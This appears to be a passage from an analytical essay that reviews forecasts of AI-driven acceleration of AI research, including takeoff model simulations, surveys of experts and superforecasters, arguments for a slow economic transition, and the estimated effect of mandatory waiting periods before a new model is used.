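Doubling software efficiency adds roughly 4.5 ECI points. If taste doubles every 8 points, this makes each experiment 1.48 times as useful. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, it makes each experiment 1.97 times as useful. If r is 1.5, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.59 times as much research as the last. With the slower improvement in taste, that doubling takes 7% longer, so progress gradually slows. With the faster improvement, it takes 19% less time, so progress accelerates.

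Over 10,000 simulations, the change had a large effect:

| Result | Kokotajlo's estimate | TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 (2030.5) | Late 2028 (2028.9) |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations assume that the recent trend continues for years, that it holds in frontier research as well as on tasks that fit on one chip, and that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve equally fast. The last assumption looks weakest, because models have done poorly at choosing between research projects. The trend's 95% interval extends to 8.8 points per doubling, so the data don't rule out Kokotajlo's original figure.

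### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic moved the forecasts even more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

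In the update, Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one before 2029, and the others had expected it later. Their estimates of the chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Together, these forecasts imply a good chance that AI that can replace nearly every expert will arrive only months after AI that can replace AI researchers.

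They checked the date with several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated continue | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
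| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them rely on METR's assessment or on data from the same company. METR estimates that the overall speedup is a factor of 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.6. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists other people who shortened their forecasts, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. They were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

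The group's dates have also moved in both directions. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median up from late 2029 to mid-2028. Swings this large suggest that the next important measurement could move the dates by years again.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the update gives AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. If Anthropic had twice the experimental compute that its past trend implies, its models would improve 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli thinks it very likely had more than the trend implies, since a company whose researchers become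 more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. This would matter for the forecast because a company can't keep raising its experimental compute above trend for long.

Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers about this kind of trade. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3. That figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's do. But it is probably more trustworthy than an answer to "how many times faster are you?" because the question makes people consider what they would sacrifice.

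### What researchers and forecasters expected in 2025

Interviews by Field and colleagues show how much researchers' expectations depend on where they work. The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Each spoke for 40 to 60 minutes about whether AI would automate AI research, what might prevent that and what the risks were.

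Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 17 described much the same route, from coding assistants to systems that do research alone. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. In 16 interviews, people gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

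Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers had seen supposed limits disappear one after another, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, and the companies gain from impressing investors. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism and makes it professionally risky to talk about an intelligence explosion. Ten of the 25 interviewees were found through personal contacts and recommendations, so the proportions are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

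METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. The main question asked for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would be a threefold acceleration.

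The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

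The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as a doubling of the world's energy use in a single year or a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they were asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match people in every area and transform energy use. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent this. With only 18 participants, the exact medians mean little, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

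### Whose forecasts have held up

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that events the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

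| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

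Technical expertise didn't guarantee good forecasts. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one involving the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, and events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, scored it a little more harshly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), at about 65% and later 75%. If events again move at 70% to 90% of the pace the *AI 2027* group expects, something it expects in twelve months will take 13 to 17, and a superhuman AI researcher forecast for late 2027 would arrive in the first half of 2028.

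This record on AI capabilities is a good reason to give the superforecasters' 8% less weight than the experts' 20%, and to move company leaders' dates later instead of dismissing them. But 18 months of unusually fast progress will make anyone who tends to guess high look accurate. Most of the questions also concerned trends already under way, so they gave forecasters little practice at predicting whether a feedback loop will take off.

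Most forecasters, however, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The superforecasters' doubts about energy use therefore deserve more weight than their doubts about benchmarks.

### The case for a slow transition

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the traditional argument for a gradual takeoff. Limited compute keeps AI from becoming much more intelligent quickly, and factories and regulation keep it from changing the economy quickly. On this view, AI gets a little better, automates a little more of the economy, including some chip production, and uses the extra chips to get better again, in a process that takes decades. Defenders of a fast takeoff reply, as Davidson does, that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. This weakens the compute bottleneck but not the bottleneck from factories and regulation.

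Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broader case for a slow economic transition in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Adoption is limited by how quickly people and organisations change. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until the owner had rearranged the whole building. Organisations have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

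Some economists reach a similar conclusion by estimating the value of the tasks AI can take over. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 4.6% of tasks in that time, with an average cost saving of about 14%, and multiplied the two figures. The method is reasonable for small changes, but the inputs reflect the AI of 2023. If AI could do half of all tasks at half the cost, the same multiplication would give 25%. The method also leaves out faster invention, where AI could have its largest effect.

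The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI company can speed up its own research without waiting for others to adopt AI. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its coding to Claude in little over a year. New companies built around AI could also avoid the reorganising that slowed factory owners, and sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work for existing companies. But software companies face unusually few obstacles. A hospital can't replace its procedures overnight, and a new company that wants to sell drugs needs the same approvals as an old one.

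Tadepalli adds an objection that applies even to AI that nobody has to adopt. METR's report shows AI getting better at AI research, but going from there to beating top experts in every field may depend on data from outside AI research. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might design better ways to learn surgery or diplomacy and still lack the experience to learn from. METR measured nothing at Anthropic that is relevant to this step, so the 35% to 65% forecast for AI that beats top experts is much less secure than the forecast for AI research.

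### When the effects would reach the physical economy

Highly capable AI can exist years before most people's lives change. Suppose AI that beats top experts at everything arrived at the end of 2027. It could improve software the same day, but a drug it designed in January 2028 would not reach patients until 2035 if clinical trials took seven years. Doubling the output of electricity and other utilities would take two to four years even in Binder's model of an economy that automates as fast as it can.

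Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is superhuman in general might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. A slow physical transition would therefore delay many of AI's benefits without necessarily delaying its dangers by as much.

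Someone can consistently expect both superintelligence in 2028 and ordinary economic growth until 2030, unless they also think AI could build and run its own factories within months or make clinical trials unnecessary by predicting their results. The available evidence on laboratories and factories suggests that the transition is more likely to take years than months in most physical industries.

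### What a mandatory wait would change

All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

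Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the latest AI Futures takeoff model. The delay to superintelligence is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the one before, a wait of W days costs about

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

With a 60-day wait and a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, the company loses 20 days. Over six generations of models, that adds up to 120 days, close to Gould and Bostock's 126. If research had stopped completely during each wait, the delay would have been 360 days.

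Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which delays superintelligence by 37 days in the same simulations. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic is also postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Neither measure slows Anthropic's competitors.

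A wait would matter more if takeoff were very fast. If a company could produce a much better model every two weeks, a 60-day rule would leave its researchers four generations behind, and s would be far above 1.5. Under the rule, a new model could help build its successor at most six times a year, which would rule out the most extreme acceleration. This limit depends on what counts as a new model. A company that kept improving an old model's tools, or continued its training in small steps, might never trigger the wait.

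Amodei hopes pacing will gain a year or two for safety research to catch up, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these waits would gain far less. By the formula, six generations of models with s at 1.5 would need waits of about six months each to add one year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than the American lead over China, so Lifland argues such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.
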